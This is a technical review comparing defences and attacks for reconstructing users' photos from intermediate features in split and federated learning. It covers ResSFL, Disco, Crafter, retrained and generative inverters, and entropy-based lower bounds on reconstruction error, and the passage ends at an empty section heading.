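The results look worse when measured by SSIM. The same reconstructions averaged 0.547, although the encoder was trained specifically to lower that score. The mean image scored 0.145 on varied natural images in tests by Hoefler and colleagues, so much of the photos' structure probably survived, with the wrong colours or brightness. MobileNet-V2 split after its second layer met the target with an MSE of 0.020, but its reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.787.

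Some of the errors are also suspiciously high. When the clients froze the CIFAR-10 encoder and used it for CIFAR-100, the best attacking inverter had an MSE of 0.077, which is higher than an attacker would get by submitting the mean image every time. The inverter had evidently not learned to use the features well, so other CIFAR-100 results in the study may overstate the protection too.

### The comparison with other defences

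Li and colleagues compared ResSFL with six alternatives on CIFAR-100. Three damage the features by adding random noise, setting random features to zero (dropout) or keeping only the largest. A fourth adds adversarial noise computed from an inverter's gradient, the method Wen, Yiu and Hui had proposed for class scores. A fifth uses a bottleneck without adversarial training.

The sixth alternative penalises *distance correlation*, which measures whether inputs that are far apart also have features that are far apart. For a batch of inputs $x_j$ with features $z_j$, let $A_{jk}$ be the distance between $x_j$ and $x_k$, and $B_{jk}$ the distance between $z_j$ and $z_k$, after shifting both tables so that every row and column averages zero. Then

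$$\mathrm{dCor}^2=\frac{\sum_{j,k}A_{jk}B_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}A_{jk}^2\;\sum_{j,k}B_{jk}^2}}$$

When computed over a whole population rather than a batch, it is zero only if the features are independent of the input. The encoder can minimise it without a simulated inverter.

The table gives the mildest and the strongest setting of each defence:

| Defence | Accuracy | MSE, best inverter |
|---|---|---|
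| None | 68.5% | 0.005 |
| Random (Laplacian) noise | 65.4% to 58.4% | 0.006 to 0.011 |
| Dropout | 64.2% to 57.8% | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Keeping the largest features | 65.4% to 50.4% | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Adversarial noise | 65.8% to 62.0% | 0.007 to 0.018 |
| Distance correlation | 63.6% to 62.1% | 0.009 to 0.019 |
| Bottleneck alone | 64.4% to 58.0% | 0.008 to 0.020 |
| ResSFL | 67.5% | 0.050 |

ResSFL easily outperforms the other methods, but its encoder had already trained on CIFAR-10, and the paper mentions no such pre-training for the others. The accuracies suggest that this helped. A bottleneck of eight channels alone gave 63.4%, while ResSFL, which adds an adversarial penalty to the same bottleneck, reached 67.5%. The penalty is unlikely to have raised accuracy by four points, but 50,000 more training photos might well have. The undefended classifier apparently had no pre-training either,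 so ResSFL may reduce accuracy by more than the one point measured.

The noise, dropout and pruning methods were also at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues applied them only after the model was trained, so the task head could not adapt to the degraded features.

A fairer comparison would pre-train every method on CIFAR-10. In the paper's closest run, clients fine-tuned the expert's resistant encoder without an inverter. That gave 67.9% accuracy and an MSE of 0.022, so the clients' own adversarial training accounts for the rise in MSE from 0.022 to 0.050. The comparison does not separate the effect of the expert's adversarial training from the benefit of pre-training itself.

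### ResSFL under a different attack

*Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests ResSFL again, as a baseline for a method that raises the conditional entropy of the input given the features. Xia, Yu and colleagues gave every defence, including ResSFL, an eight-channel bottleneck. They used two attacks. One was an inverter slightly larger than the largest used by Li and colleagues, and the other added a GAN loss. For each dataset, the table shows the lower of the two errors on test photos and the higher of the two SSIM scores.

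| Dataset | Bottleneck alone: accuracy | Bottleneck alone: MSE | ResSFL: accuracy | ResSFL: MSE | ResSFL: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 0.0041 | 89.7% | 0.0240 | 0.639 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 0.0007 | 66.9% | 0.0020 | 0.935 |
| TinyImageNet | 52.8% | 0.0092 | 52.0% | 0.0161 | 0.552 |
| FaceScrub | 85.1% | 0.0025 | 79.6% | 0.0112 | 0.745 |

On CIFAR-100, the dataset used for ResSFL's main result, the reconstructions were almost perfect. The error was 0.0020 instead of 0.050, and even the attack without a GAN loss reached 0.0052. CIFAR-10 was better protected than CIFAR-100, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found.

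The later study's setup favoured the attacker. Xia and colleagues tested split inference and trained their inverters on the classifier's own 50,000 training photos, which a server in split federated learning would not have. They also don't mention an expert or a transfer step, so they seem to have trained the encoder directly on each task. Their attack was also much more successful against the plain bottleneck (0.0007, compared with 0.013 for Li and colleagues), so much of the gap probably comes from the attack rather than from a poor copy of ResSFL.

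Training against an inverter still helped in every row, raising the reconstruction error to between 1.7 and 6 times its value with the bottleneck alone. It usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. On faces, accuracy fell by 5.5 points, far less than the 17 that Li and colleagues lost when they transferred an encoder from CIFAR-10. The bottleneck results are also a warning, because they show that 512 numbers are enough to carry a small photo almost intact.

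### Vertical federated learning

Two organisations may also hold different information about the same people. In *vertical federated learning*, the party with the input data runs the encoder, and the party with the labels runs the task head. *Defending against Reconstruction Attack in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2021) studies a media platform that knows what its users view and an online shop that knows which of them later bought something. Together they predict purchases from more than 42 million records. The platform wants to stop the shop from reconstructing users' viewing histories.

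The researchers train the platform's encoder with three penalties, the first of which comes from a simulated inverter $g$. They found the usual minimax training unstable, so they put a *gradient reversal* layer between the encoder and the inverter. This layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass but flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so one update trains the inverter to reconstruct the inputs and the encoder to prevent it. The minimax objective stays the same, and Wu and colleagues had found gradient reversal unstable when hiding attributes in video.

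The second penalty pulls the reconstruction towards random noise $n$, drawn afresh each time. Because the noise is independent of the features $z$ and has some mean $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(z)-n\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(z)-m\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

On average, then, the encoder learns to make the inverter output a constant, and the randomness contributes nothing. Bounded targets like this one make training more stable. The third penalty is the logarithm of the distance correlation.

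Together, the three parts of the defence raised the error of a newly trained inverter by 9.5% and lowered the distance correlation by 41%. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer, fell by 2.25%. Plain Gaussian noise on the features, at a well-chosen strength, matched the defence on AUC and reconstruction error. It did worse only on distance correlation, which the defence was trained directly to reduce. Sun and colleagues add that the noise was much harder to tune.

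They attribute the tie to both defences pushing the reconstruction towards the average input. If so, the undefended inverter was less than 10% better than guessing the average, and there was little to protect. They report no results for the simulated inverter on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CausShield*, tested ResSFL in a vertical setting, where each party holds part of every image. ResSFL lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62.2% to 55.6%. They attacked it with UnSplit, which searches for the photo and the encoder's weights at the same time and needs no photos of its own. On five example photos, ResSFL raised the reconstruction error from 0.063–0.069 to 0.109–0.179. But UnSplit was a weak test, because its error without the defence was already about what the mean colour would give. It did recover some structure, and ResSFL reduced the structural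 similarity (SSIM) from 0.30–0.47 to 0.22–0.34.

URVFL, the second and stronger attack, uses a dishonest server that sends malicious gradients. Jiang and colleagues say that ResSFL resisted it well, but they support this with example pictures rather than scores.

### Attacks without access to the encoder

In vertical federated learning, the party with the labels never receives the encoder. Sun and colleagues argue that a real attacker could not train the inverter they used for evaluation, because it would have no inputs to pair with the features. Zhu, Luo and colleagues showed in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) that a server can overcome this limitation if it has labelled photos of a similar kind. Their attack, SDAR, follows the protocol exactly, so the client has nothing to detect.

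The server builds an imitation encoder $\tilde E$ and trains it on its own photos $x'$ with labels $y'$, using the real task head $h$:

$$\min_{\tilde E}\;\ell\big(h(\tilde E(x')),\,y'\big)+\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{real}}\big(D_1(\tilde E(x'))\big)$$

The first term is low when the real task head can use the imitation's features. In the second, the discriminator $D_1$ learns to tell the imitation's features from the client's, and $\ell_{\text{real}}$ is low when $D_1$ classifies the imitation's features as the client's. Meanwhile, an inverter learns to reconstruct the server's photos from the imitation's features. A second discriminator helps train the inverter to produce images that look like real photos when it is given the client's features.

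On CIFAR-10, with the client running seven blocks of ResNet-20, SDAR reached an MSE of 0.0212. Without the two discriminators, the error was 0.0607, close to the error from guessing the mean colour. When the server did not know the encoder's architecture, the error rose only to 0.0258.

Zhu and colleagues present these as high-quality reconstructions, although an error of 0.0212 would meet ResSFL's target of 0.02 for resisting reconstruction. Of the defences they tried, dropout and penalties on large weights barely helped. Penalising distance correlation raised the error on CIFAR-100 from 0.0220 to 0.0433 at the highest setting, but they still found the pictures recognisable. They call this defence impractical because training accuracy fell from 96% to 75%. At half the highest setting, the error was 0.0414 and training accuracy was 94%, which looks like a reasonable trade-off unless accuracy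 on new photos fell by more.

They did not test an encoder trained against an inverter. Such a test matters more where clients keep their encoders private than in split federated learning, where the server has the encoder and can attack it directly, as Li and colleagues assumed. To attack distance correlation, Zhu and colleagues trained their imitation of the client's encoder with the same penalty the client used, and an attacker could presumably copy an adversarial penalty in the same way. Jiang and colleagues describe SDAR as one of the two attacks with the best reconstructions, but they did not run it against ResSFL.

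## Tests with stronger and retrained inverters

An encoder's weights stay fixed once the app ships, but attackers can keep improving their inverters while people use it. They can also choose designs that the developer never simulated, as Wang and colleagues pointed out when they proposed AdvFace. In 2022, researchers who had not developed the defence began publishing stronger attacks on it. They reached different conclusions, partly because they trained their inverters on different features.

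### Translating protected features into ordinary ones

In 2022, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, attacked adversarially trained encoders with a method called *sensitive feature distillation*. The attacker has black-box access to the protected encoder $E$. The attack has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, with no defence, on the attacker's photos. The early layers of this *shadow model* form an ordinary encoder, $E_s$.
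2. Run each photo $x_j$ through both encoders and train a translator $m$ to turn protected features into ordinary ones, by minimising $\sum_j \lVert m(E(x_j)) - E_s(x_j)\rVert^2$.
3. Train an inverter $g$ on the translated features, by minimising $\sum_j \lVert g(m(E(x_j))) - x_j\rVert^2$.

The second and third steps alternate. To reconstruct a stranger's photo, the attacker passes its features through the translator and then the inverter.

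The translator's only input is the protected features, so it cannot add information about the stranger's photo. A good enough plain inverter could recover anything the attack recovers, so the attack measures how far a plain inverter falls short.

The main test used CelebA photos, a ResNet-50 that predicts gender, and a privacy weight of 5. The attacker had 81,040 photos. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a plain inverter directly on the protected features.

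| Split after | MSE, undefended | MSE, defended, plain inverter | MSE, defended, with translator | Change in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second block | 0.010 | 0.124 | 0.032 | −74.2% |
| Third block | 0.020 | 0.189 | 0.144 | −23.8% |
| Fourth block | 0.038 | 0.216 | 0.193 | −10.6% |
| Average pooling | 0.067 | 0.187 | 0.184 | −1.6% |
| Fully connected layer | 0.124 | 0.216 | 0.221 | +2.3% |

At the second block, SSIM rose from 0.370 to 0.618, compared with 0.785 for an undefended encoder. The 74.2% improvement over the existing attack cited in the paper's introduction is the largest gain in the study. At average pooling, the error fell by only 0.003, and at the fully connected layer, the translator made the attack slightly worse.

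In the hardest cases on both CelebA and CIFAR-10, the plain inverter's errors level off at about 0.23, which suggests that the pixels run from −1 to 1. On that scale, guessing the average face every time would give an error of roughly 0.2 on CelebA, and from the fourth block onwards both attacks did little better than that. The undefended encoder leaked much more at the fourth block and at average pooling, so the defence helped there against these two attacks. Either it removed most of the detail, or neither attack could recover what was left.

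In some cases, the plain inverter reconstructed inputs poorly. On handwritten digits, its error at the first layer was 0.442, worse than the error of about 0.38 that a uniform grey picture would give. The translator reduced the error to 0.132, so some of the reported gain may come from correcting a badly trained baseline.

The translator also adds layers, and Yang and colleagues did not test the same larger network without the shadow model's features. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-16 target and a privacy weight of 2, they tried shadow models with three architectures, which classified 72%, 65% and 61% of photos correctly. The reconstruction errors at the first block were 0.084, 0.082 and 0.078, compared with 0.220 for the plain inverter. The least accurate shadow model gave the lowest error, so the attacker evidently does not need a faithful copy of the target. The extra layers may account for most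 of the improvement, though rough but image-like features might also be enough of a guide.

In the results of Xiao and colleagues, defended features looked safest at the very first layer, where they faced the smallest inverter. Against the stronger attack, however, the earliest split on CelebA was by far the least safe. Yang and colleagues suggest splitting after at least one fully connected layer, but the phone would then have to run almost the whole network.

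### Noise and dropout at the same accuracy

Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on two simpler defences, Laplacian noise and dropout. Li and colleagues had found both far worse than adversarial training, but had added them to a classifier that was already trained. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier with the noise or dropout in place, so it could adapt.

A fair comparison needs settings with similar task accuracy. The table gives the closest matches on CIFAR-10.

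| Split after | Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, plain inverter | SSIM, with translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | Adversarial, weight 2 | 79.8% | 0.457 | 0.678 |
| First block | Dropout of 90% | 79.9% | 0.537 | 0.653 |
| Second block | Adversarial, weight 2 | 81.8% | 0.167 | 0.331 |
| Second block | Dropout of 90% | 81.9% | 0.217 | 0.323 |
| Second block | Adversarial, weight 1 | 83.5% | 0.380 | 0.497 |
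| Second block | Noise, scale 10 | 84.3% | 0.409 | 0.486 |
| Third block | Adversarial, weight 1 | 83.4% | 0.153 | 0.167 |
| Third block | Noise, scale 10 | 84.9% | 0.130 | 0.149 |

At the first two blocks, adversarial training looks better than the other defenses against the plain inverter, but the translator removes that advantage. At the second block, for example, adversarial training scores 0.331 and dropout 0.323 at about 82% accuracy. At the third block, noise gives slightly better protection and higher accuracy. Yang and colleagues report no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

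Adversarial training did clearly worse than 70% dropout in one setting, a privacy weight of 1 at the first block. The classifier was 83.1% accurate, and even the plain inverter could recover its photos almost fully (an SSIM of 0.945). Dropout gave 83.7% accuracy and an SSIM of 0.821 with the translator.

The comparison doesn't account for repeated inputs, which weaken random defences. If a user sends the same photo five times, 90% dropout zeroes a different selection of features each time, so the attacker sees about 41% of them in total instead of 10%. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can reduce it by averaging several copies. An adversarially trained encoder normally sends the same features every time, so the attacker learns nothing more from repeated copies.

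### An inverter that keeps learning

The Crafter paper points out that joint training does not necessarily end with the worst-case inverter, and that the attacker moves last, after the developer releases the encoder. In their talk slides, Wang and colleagues describe the end of training as a stationary point rather than an equilibrium. At a stationary point, neither side gains from a small adjustment, but a larger change or a different inverter may still succeed.

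To test this, Wang and colleagues kept training the inverter after freezing the encoder. One of their targets was Disco, a related defence from 2021 that also trains against an inverter and adds a pruning network to set the most revealing feature channels to zero. They measured identification, the share of reconstructions that a face recogniser assigns to the right person. The recogniser had trained on other photos of the same people, which the attacker never saw.

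On LFW photos, the first attack identified nobody, a result Wang and colleagues call "false security". After further training on protected features, the same inverter succeeded 63%, 60% and 47% of the time at privacy weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Encoders trained with Xiao and colleagues' method showed the same pattern on both LFW and CelebA.

Retraining the inverter did not completely undo Disco's defence. Without any defence, the black-box attack identified 93% of the people in the LFW photos, and Disco still lowered that figure by 30 to 46 percentage points after retraining. It is unknown whether Disco would lower it as much against a larger inverter.

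### What the first inverter had seen

The jump from zero depends on how weak the first attack was. According to its listed settings, the retrained attack starts from the first inverter and trains it for 70 more epochs on pairs of photos and protected features. This extra training would make little sense if the first inverter had already been trained on such pairs. The score of zero also suggests that the first inverter had been trained only on ordinary features and could not decode the protected ones.

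| Test | Features used to train the first inverter | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | Protected | None |
| Feature distillation (2022) | Protected | Adds a translator and a shadow model |
| Crafter's comparison (2024) | Apparently ordinary | Trains further on protected features |

Xiao and colleagues had already trained a new inverter on the finished encoder's features, so the retraining result does not contradict their measurements. The warning applies to developers who rely on the simulated inverter's error at the end of training, or who test the encoder with an inverter built for an undefended model.

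This explains much of the difference between Crafter's conclusion and the original one, but not the feature distillation results. In those tests, both inverters had trained on protected features, and the one with the translator still did much better at early splits. Testing with a retrained inverter is necessary, but that inverter can still be too weak.

The split point also accounts for some of the disagreement. The main encoder of Xiao and colleagues reduces a photo to 1,000 features, whereas Crafter's comparison splits the network after the first few layers. The smaller of Crafter's encoders turns a CelebA photo of 12,288 numbers into 16,384 features, which can hold plenty of detail that one inverter misses and another recovers.

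### Searching for a matching face

Wang and colleagues also used a white-box attack that does not train an inverter on the features. The attacker first trains a face generator on public photos, then adjusts the generator's input, over 600 steps on CelebA, to make the encoder's output for the generated face match the intercepted features. An encoder cannot defeat this attack just by putting its features in an unfamiliar format, because the attacker runs the same encoder on every candidate face.

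On CelebA, the search identified 49% of people from undefended features. Adversarial training lowered this to about 30%, but it also cut the mean AUC for the 40 attribute predictions by 0.20. This is a severe drop, since AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Crafter reduced identification to 8.6% and lowered the AUC by 0.05. Disco protected the photos well, but its AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

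The loss of 0.20 is suspicious because the defence had almost no effect on the task score when Xiao and colleagues split their network early. They used a different score and network, but a developer following their method would be unlikely to accept a classifier this poor. Wang and colleagues may have used privacy weights that were too high for their version of the loss function, or trained it less carefully than their own method. They tried only three weights (0.1, 0.5 and 0.8). Researchers who propose a rival defence have little incentive to tune the baseline well, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

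Crafter computes a new perturbation for each photo, which took 27 to 54 seconds on a desktop graphics card, whereas an adversarially trained encoder takes no longer to run than an ordinary one. This also slows attackers, who would need about 75 hours on one such card to produce protected features for 10,000 LFW photos before retraining an inverter on them.

The argument that Crafter resists retraining is only partly convincing. Crafter pushes the simulated attacker's reconstructions towards average faces, so an attacker who retrains the face generator has to match real photos with unrelated average ones. Wang and colleagues reason that this can only make the attack worse. But an inverter works from the protected features, which still support good predictions of 40 attributes, so they must contain information about the photo that an inverter can learn from. In the experiments, retrained inverters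 did no better against Crafter than the first ones had, which is useful evidence about the inverters tested but not a general result.

A different attack did weaken Crafter. When a user sent the same batch of photos five times, the attacker could average the five sets of features, which raised identification from 8.6% to 20.3%. Wang and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the photos within each batch, which reduced identification to zero. They acknowledge that future attacks may get past the current version.

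### Generative inverters of 2025 and 2026

Most of these tests used inverters that output a single blurry estimate or searched a fairly simple face generator. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) search more thoroughly in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*. They sample many random inputs to StyleGAN2, a stronger face generator, keep the promising ones and adjust them until the features match. They then go through the generator block by block, adjusting the values that pass from one block to the next. Early blocks control the face's overall appearance, and later blocks control the detail. Limiting how far these values can move keeps the result looking like a face.

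The newer attacks do much better than older ones. The table shows the SSIM of reconstructions from an undefended ResNet-18 on CelebA. A higher score means a better attack.

| Attack | Earliest split | Latest split |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search (2019) | 0.731 | 0.310 |
| Trained inverter (2019) | 0.764 | 0.642 |
| Search with a face generator (2023) | 0.885 | 0.636 |
| Block-by-block search (2025) | 0.945 | 0.697 |

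The new search relies on the encoder's weights. When Qiu and colleagues withheld the weights and searched without gradients, SSIM at the earliest split fell to 0.591. The plain trained inverter, which also doesn't need the weights, reached 0.764.

Ren and colleagues built a black-box inverter on Stable Diffusion. When it reconstructed images from AlexNet features, a separate classifier recognised the object in 28.8% of them, compared with 16.1% for the best of the older attacks. The classifier still recognised the object in 36.8% of the images reconstructed from the last of ResNet-50's four main stages. Splitting a network late therefore offers less protection than the blurry reconstructions of 2019 suggested, at least when the encoder has no other defence.

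Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Perera and colleagues tested an encoder trained by the method Xiao and colleagues proposed. Both teams attacked Disco, the closest case, but neither says whether its version was trained against an inverter. These results therefore show how much stronger attacks have become, but give only a hint of how well adversarially trained encoders would resist them.

This limited evidence is not encouraging, since Disco lowered the SSIM of the block-by-block search only from 0.945 to 0.922 at the earliest split. But Qiu and colleagues used a pruning ratio of just 0.1, which probably left most channels in place. NoPeek lowered SSIM further, to 0.785. The paper describes NoPeek as adversarial training, but it penalises distance correlation.

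Perera and colleagues used a pruning ratio of 0.4 on ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, and retrained every inverter on the defended features. As an alternative, they compressed the features heavily with JPEG. They then ran a segmentation network on the recovered images to test how well it could find and outline objects. The table gives the segmentation network's mean average precision.

| Inverter | No defence | Disco | JPEG compression |
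|---|---|---|---|
| DO, one of the weaker baselines | 11.7% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| One-step generative inverter (2025) | 62.7% | 55.0% | 34.2% |
| Newest generative inverter (2026) | 65.9% | 60.2% | 37.7% |

Disco appeared to remove more than half of the usable content when tested with DO, but less than a tenth when tested with the newest inverter. The strength of the inverter therefore affects the estimated benefit of the defence as well as the amount of leakage.

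JPEG compression protected the photos much better than Disco and reduced accuracy less. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points with JPEG and by 2.0 with Disco. JPEG rounds off numbers before they are sent, and no inverter can recover the exact digits that rounding discards.

A sharp reconstruction can also exaggerate a leak, because a generative inverter makes up details that the features don't specify. FeatInv, another generative inverter that Perera and colleagues tested, scored best on MUSIQ, which rates image quality without comparing the image to the original. But on ConvNeXt features, its perceptual distance from the original was 0.346, about twice the 0.171 of their own method. An attacker reconstructing faces could get a flawless portrait of the wrong person. Tests of identity or of content in the original photo are therefore more informative than tests of realism.

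The newest inverter is hard to try on the main encoder of Xiao and colleagues. The inverter needs features arranged in a grid that follows the layout of the photo, but the encoder's final layer outputs a list of 1,000 numbers with no such layout. The block-by-block search does not need features in a grid.

### Misleading an inverter or removing information

An encoder can raise the simulated inverter's error by discarding detail or by keeping it in a form that this inverter decodes incorrectly, as in the earlier sign-flipping example. Only discarding the detail protects the user against someone who trains a new inverter.

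Comparing a weaker attack with a stronger one roughly shows how much of the protection came from misleading the inverter. On CelebA at the second block, adversarial training raised the plain inverter's error by 0.114, from 0.010 to 0.124. The translator lowered the error by 0.092, reversing 81% of that increase. With Disco on LFW, identification first fell by 93 percentage points, and retraining restored between 47 and 63 of them. The remaining protection in each case is an upper limit, by that measure, on how much the encoder removed, because another inverter may recover more.

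Adding noise, rounding the features, or using fewer feature values than the photo has pixel values limits what any inverter can recover, and in some cases the limit can be calculated from theory. Adversarial training alone imposes no such limit, and the early encoders in Crafter's comparison produced more feature values than the photos had pixel values.

Some defences against training-class inference, which targets the people whose photos trained the model, also work by misleading the attacker. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied three that make a face classifier overconfident about strangers. The attacker adjusts a generated face until the classifier gives the target a high probability, and an overconfident classifier does this long before the face resembles the target. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues divided the classifier's scores by a larger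 constant before converting them into probabilities, which lowers its confidence without changing any predicted label. The attack's success rate rose from 29% to 84%, compared with 90% for an undefended classifier, so the defended classifiers still held most of the information the attack needed. Overconfidence does not account for all of the protection, and two other defences worked without it. The experiment tested class scores rather than features, so it does not show that encoders trained against an inverter fail in the same way.

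## What theory says about guarantees and the cost in accuracy

The reconstruction error measured with any one inverter is only an upper bound on the error of the best possible attacker, who would do at least as well. A guarantee needs a lower bound, which failed attacks cannot provide. Information theory gives several such bounds, but ordinary adversarially trained encoders rarely meet their conditions. It also shows a limit on how much information about the input can be hidden while keeping the classifier accurate.

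### Uncertainty given the features

Xiao and colleagues restate their objective in terms of conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the input $x$ that remains once something else is known. In this version, the encoder tries to raise $H(x\mid\hat x)$, the uncertainty given the reconstruction. But the inverter computes $\hat x$ from the features $z$ alone, so $\hat x$ cannot contain anything about the photo that $z$ lacks. This is the data-processing inequality:

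$$H(x\mid\hat x)\;\ge\;H(x\mid z)$$

The encoder can raise the left side without changing the right side. This happened in the two-number example when the encoder flipped the sign of $n$ inside a band. The linear inverter output zero, which reveals nothing about $n$, even though the features determined $n$ exactly. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and write that protection against every attack would require methods that maximise $H(x\mid z)$ directly.

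Their training loop also replaces $H(x\mid\hat x)$ with the reconstruction error, and the two can move in opposite directions, as with the photographic negative.

### The smallest possible error

Suppose an attacker holds features $z$ and submits a guess $c$. Many inputs may be consistent with $z$, and the expected squared error over them is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-c\rVert^2\mid z\big]=\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(x\mid z)+\big\lVert c-\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\big\rVert^2$$

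The attacker controls only the last term, which is zero when $c$ is the average input given the features. So no inverter can have a lower mean squared error than

$$\xi=\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(x\mid z)\big]$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the input. This is the *posterior variance*, the spread of the inputs that remain possible once the features are known, averaged over photos.

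A real inverter's error is $\xi$ plus its average squared distance from the best reconstruction. A larger network or more training data can reduce that distance but not $\xi$.

In the two-number example, the posterior variance of $n$ is $v/(b^2+v)$, which is 0.5 when $b^2=v$. For photos, nobody can calculate $\xi$ directly, because that would require knowing the exact distribution of photos given every possible set of features.

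### The conditional entropy bound

Xia and colleagues prove a lower bound on $\xi$ that holds for every attack:

$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2H(x\mid z)}{d}\right)$$

The proof has three steps. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so

$$H(x\mid z)\le\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac12\log\big((2\pi e)^d\det\operatorname{Cov}(x\mid z)\big)\Big]$$

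The determinant is the product of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues and the trace is their sum. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so $\det^{1/d}\le\operatorname{Tr}/d$. The logarithm is concave, so moving the average over $z$ inside it cannot decrease the right side. This gives $H(x\mid z)\le\frac d2\log(2\pi e\,\xi)$, and solving for $\xi$ yields the bound.

For $n$ alone, with $b^2=v$, the posterior is Gaussian with variance 0.5 and entropy $\frac12\log(2\pi e\times0.5)$, so the bound is exactly 0.5. All three steps hold with equality because there is one dimension, the posterior is Gaussian, and its variance is the same for every $z$.

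With more than one dimension, the bound can be far too low. For Gaussian data, it equals the geometric mean of the posterior variances, while the true error is their arithmetic mean. Suppose the encoder also adds a little noise to $s$, so that the best inverter's error is 0.0001 on $s$ and 0.5 on $n$. The average error is 0.25, but the bound is only 0.007. If the encoder sends $s$ without noise, as it did originally, the bound falls to zero even though $n$ is no easier to recover.

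A noiseless encoder that can be inverted leaves no uncertainty about the input. For continuous inputs, the entropy is then minus infinity and the bound is zero, which is correct because some attacker can recover the input exactly. But the bound is also zero for an encoder that erases half of the input and sends the other half exactly. Most of the adversarially trained encoders described so far add no noise, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them unless they round their output. Rounding leaves only finitely many feature values, which keeps the entropy finite.

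### Training for higher conditional entropy

*Conditional entropy maximisation* (CEM) uses the bound as a training signal. Xia and colleagues add Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma_p$ to the encoder's output $\hat z$, so that the phone sends $z=\hat z+\varepsilon$. Then

$$H(x\mid z)=H(x)-I(z;\hat z)$$

where $I(z;\hat z)$ is the mutual information, the amount that the noisy features reveal about the clean ones. The encoder cannot change $H(x)$, the entropy of the photos themselves, so raising the conditional entropy means lowering $I(z;\hat z)$.

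To estimate that quantity, they model the clean features as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, three per class. Cluster $j$ contains a share $\pi_j$ of the photos and has covariance $\Sigma_j$. The loss is an upper bound on $I(z;\hat z)$:

$$\mathcal L_C=\sum_j\pi_j\left(-\log\pi_j+\frac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_j+\Sigma_p|}{|\Sigma_p|}\right)$$

At the start of each epoch, the algorithm fits the clusters to the features of all the training photos. For each batch, it assigns each photo's features to the nearest cluster, updates the clusters' weights and covariances, and trains the encoder and task head on $\mathcal L_D+\lambda_C\mathcal L_C$. $\mathcal L_D$ is the loss of whatever defence the developer already uses, which can be adversarial training, and $\lambda_C$ weights the new term.

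The logarithm of the covariances penalises spread within a cluster relative to the noise. The distance between clusters adds little to the penalty, since the terms $-\pi_j\log\pi_j$ sum to at most the logarithm of the number of clusters. The encoder can therefore keep the classes apart while giving photos of the same class similar representations.

This loss also avoids two of the training problems in the two-number example. With a single cluster, the penalty on $n$ is $\frac12\log\frac{b^2+v}{v}$. It is the same for $b$ and $-b$, so flipping the sign of $b$ does not reduce it. With $v=0.01$, its slope at $b=1$ is 0.99, compared with 0.02 for the best inverter's error. The encoder therefore gets a strong gradient even while its features are easy to invert.

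The formula assumes Gaussian clusters but remains an upper bound for clusters of any shape, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance. However, the cluster weights and covariances have to be accurate, which is difficult with many features. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training photos, so 300 clusters contain about 167 photos each on average, while the encoder outputs 512 features. A full covariance matrix estimated from 167 photos has zero variance in at least 346 directions, so it would underestimate the leak.

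Xia and colleagues also substitute a chosen constant for $H(x)$, which they could not calculate. Their entropy estimates are therefore relative, and the method does not guarantee a minimum error for any of their encoders. In a test on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise, the inverter's error rose exponentially with the estimated entropy. More noise should raise both quantities, so this is fairly weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

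### Results on top of adversarial training

The experiments added CEM to seven defences. Three of them train against a simulated inverter: ResSFL, PATROL (which also prunes the encoder) and Noise_ARL (which also adds noise). The table shows the reconstruction error on test photos without and with CEM, using the more successful of two attacks in each case.

| Dataset | PATROL | ResSFL | Noise_ARL |
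|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0293 → 0.0335 | 0.0240 → 0.0251 | 0.0336 → 0.0355 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0238 → 0.0253 | 0.0020 → 0.0046 | 0.0164 → 0.0236 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.0176 → 0.0189 | 0.0161 → 0.0173 | 0.0205 → 0.0253 |
| FaceScrub | 0.0118 → 0.0185 | 0.0112 → 0.0148 | 0.0155 → 0.0211 |

The error rose in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The reported gains, averaged over all seven defences, range from 12.9% for new photos on CIFAR-10 to 48.2% for training photos on FaceScrub. The gains for individual adversarial defences vary more, from 5% for ResSFL on CIFAR-10 to 130% on CIFAR-100, where its starting error was very low.

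These improvements still leave a good deal of leakage. The highest error in the table, 0.0355 on CIFAR-10, is a little over half the error an attacker would get by guessing the mean colour. Some of the gain for PATROL and ResSFL may come from the noise that CEM adds rather than from its loss. Noise_ARL already used noise, so it is a cleaner test of the loss. For this defence on CIFAR-10, Xia and colleagues found that raising $\lambda_C$ from 0 to 16 clearly improved the balance between accuracy and reconstruction error.

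### Bounds from the encoder's derivatives

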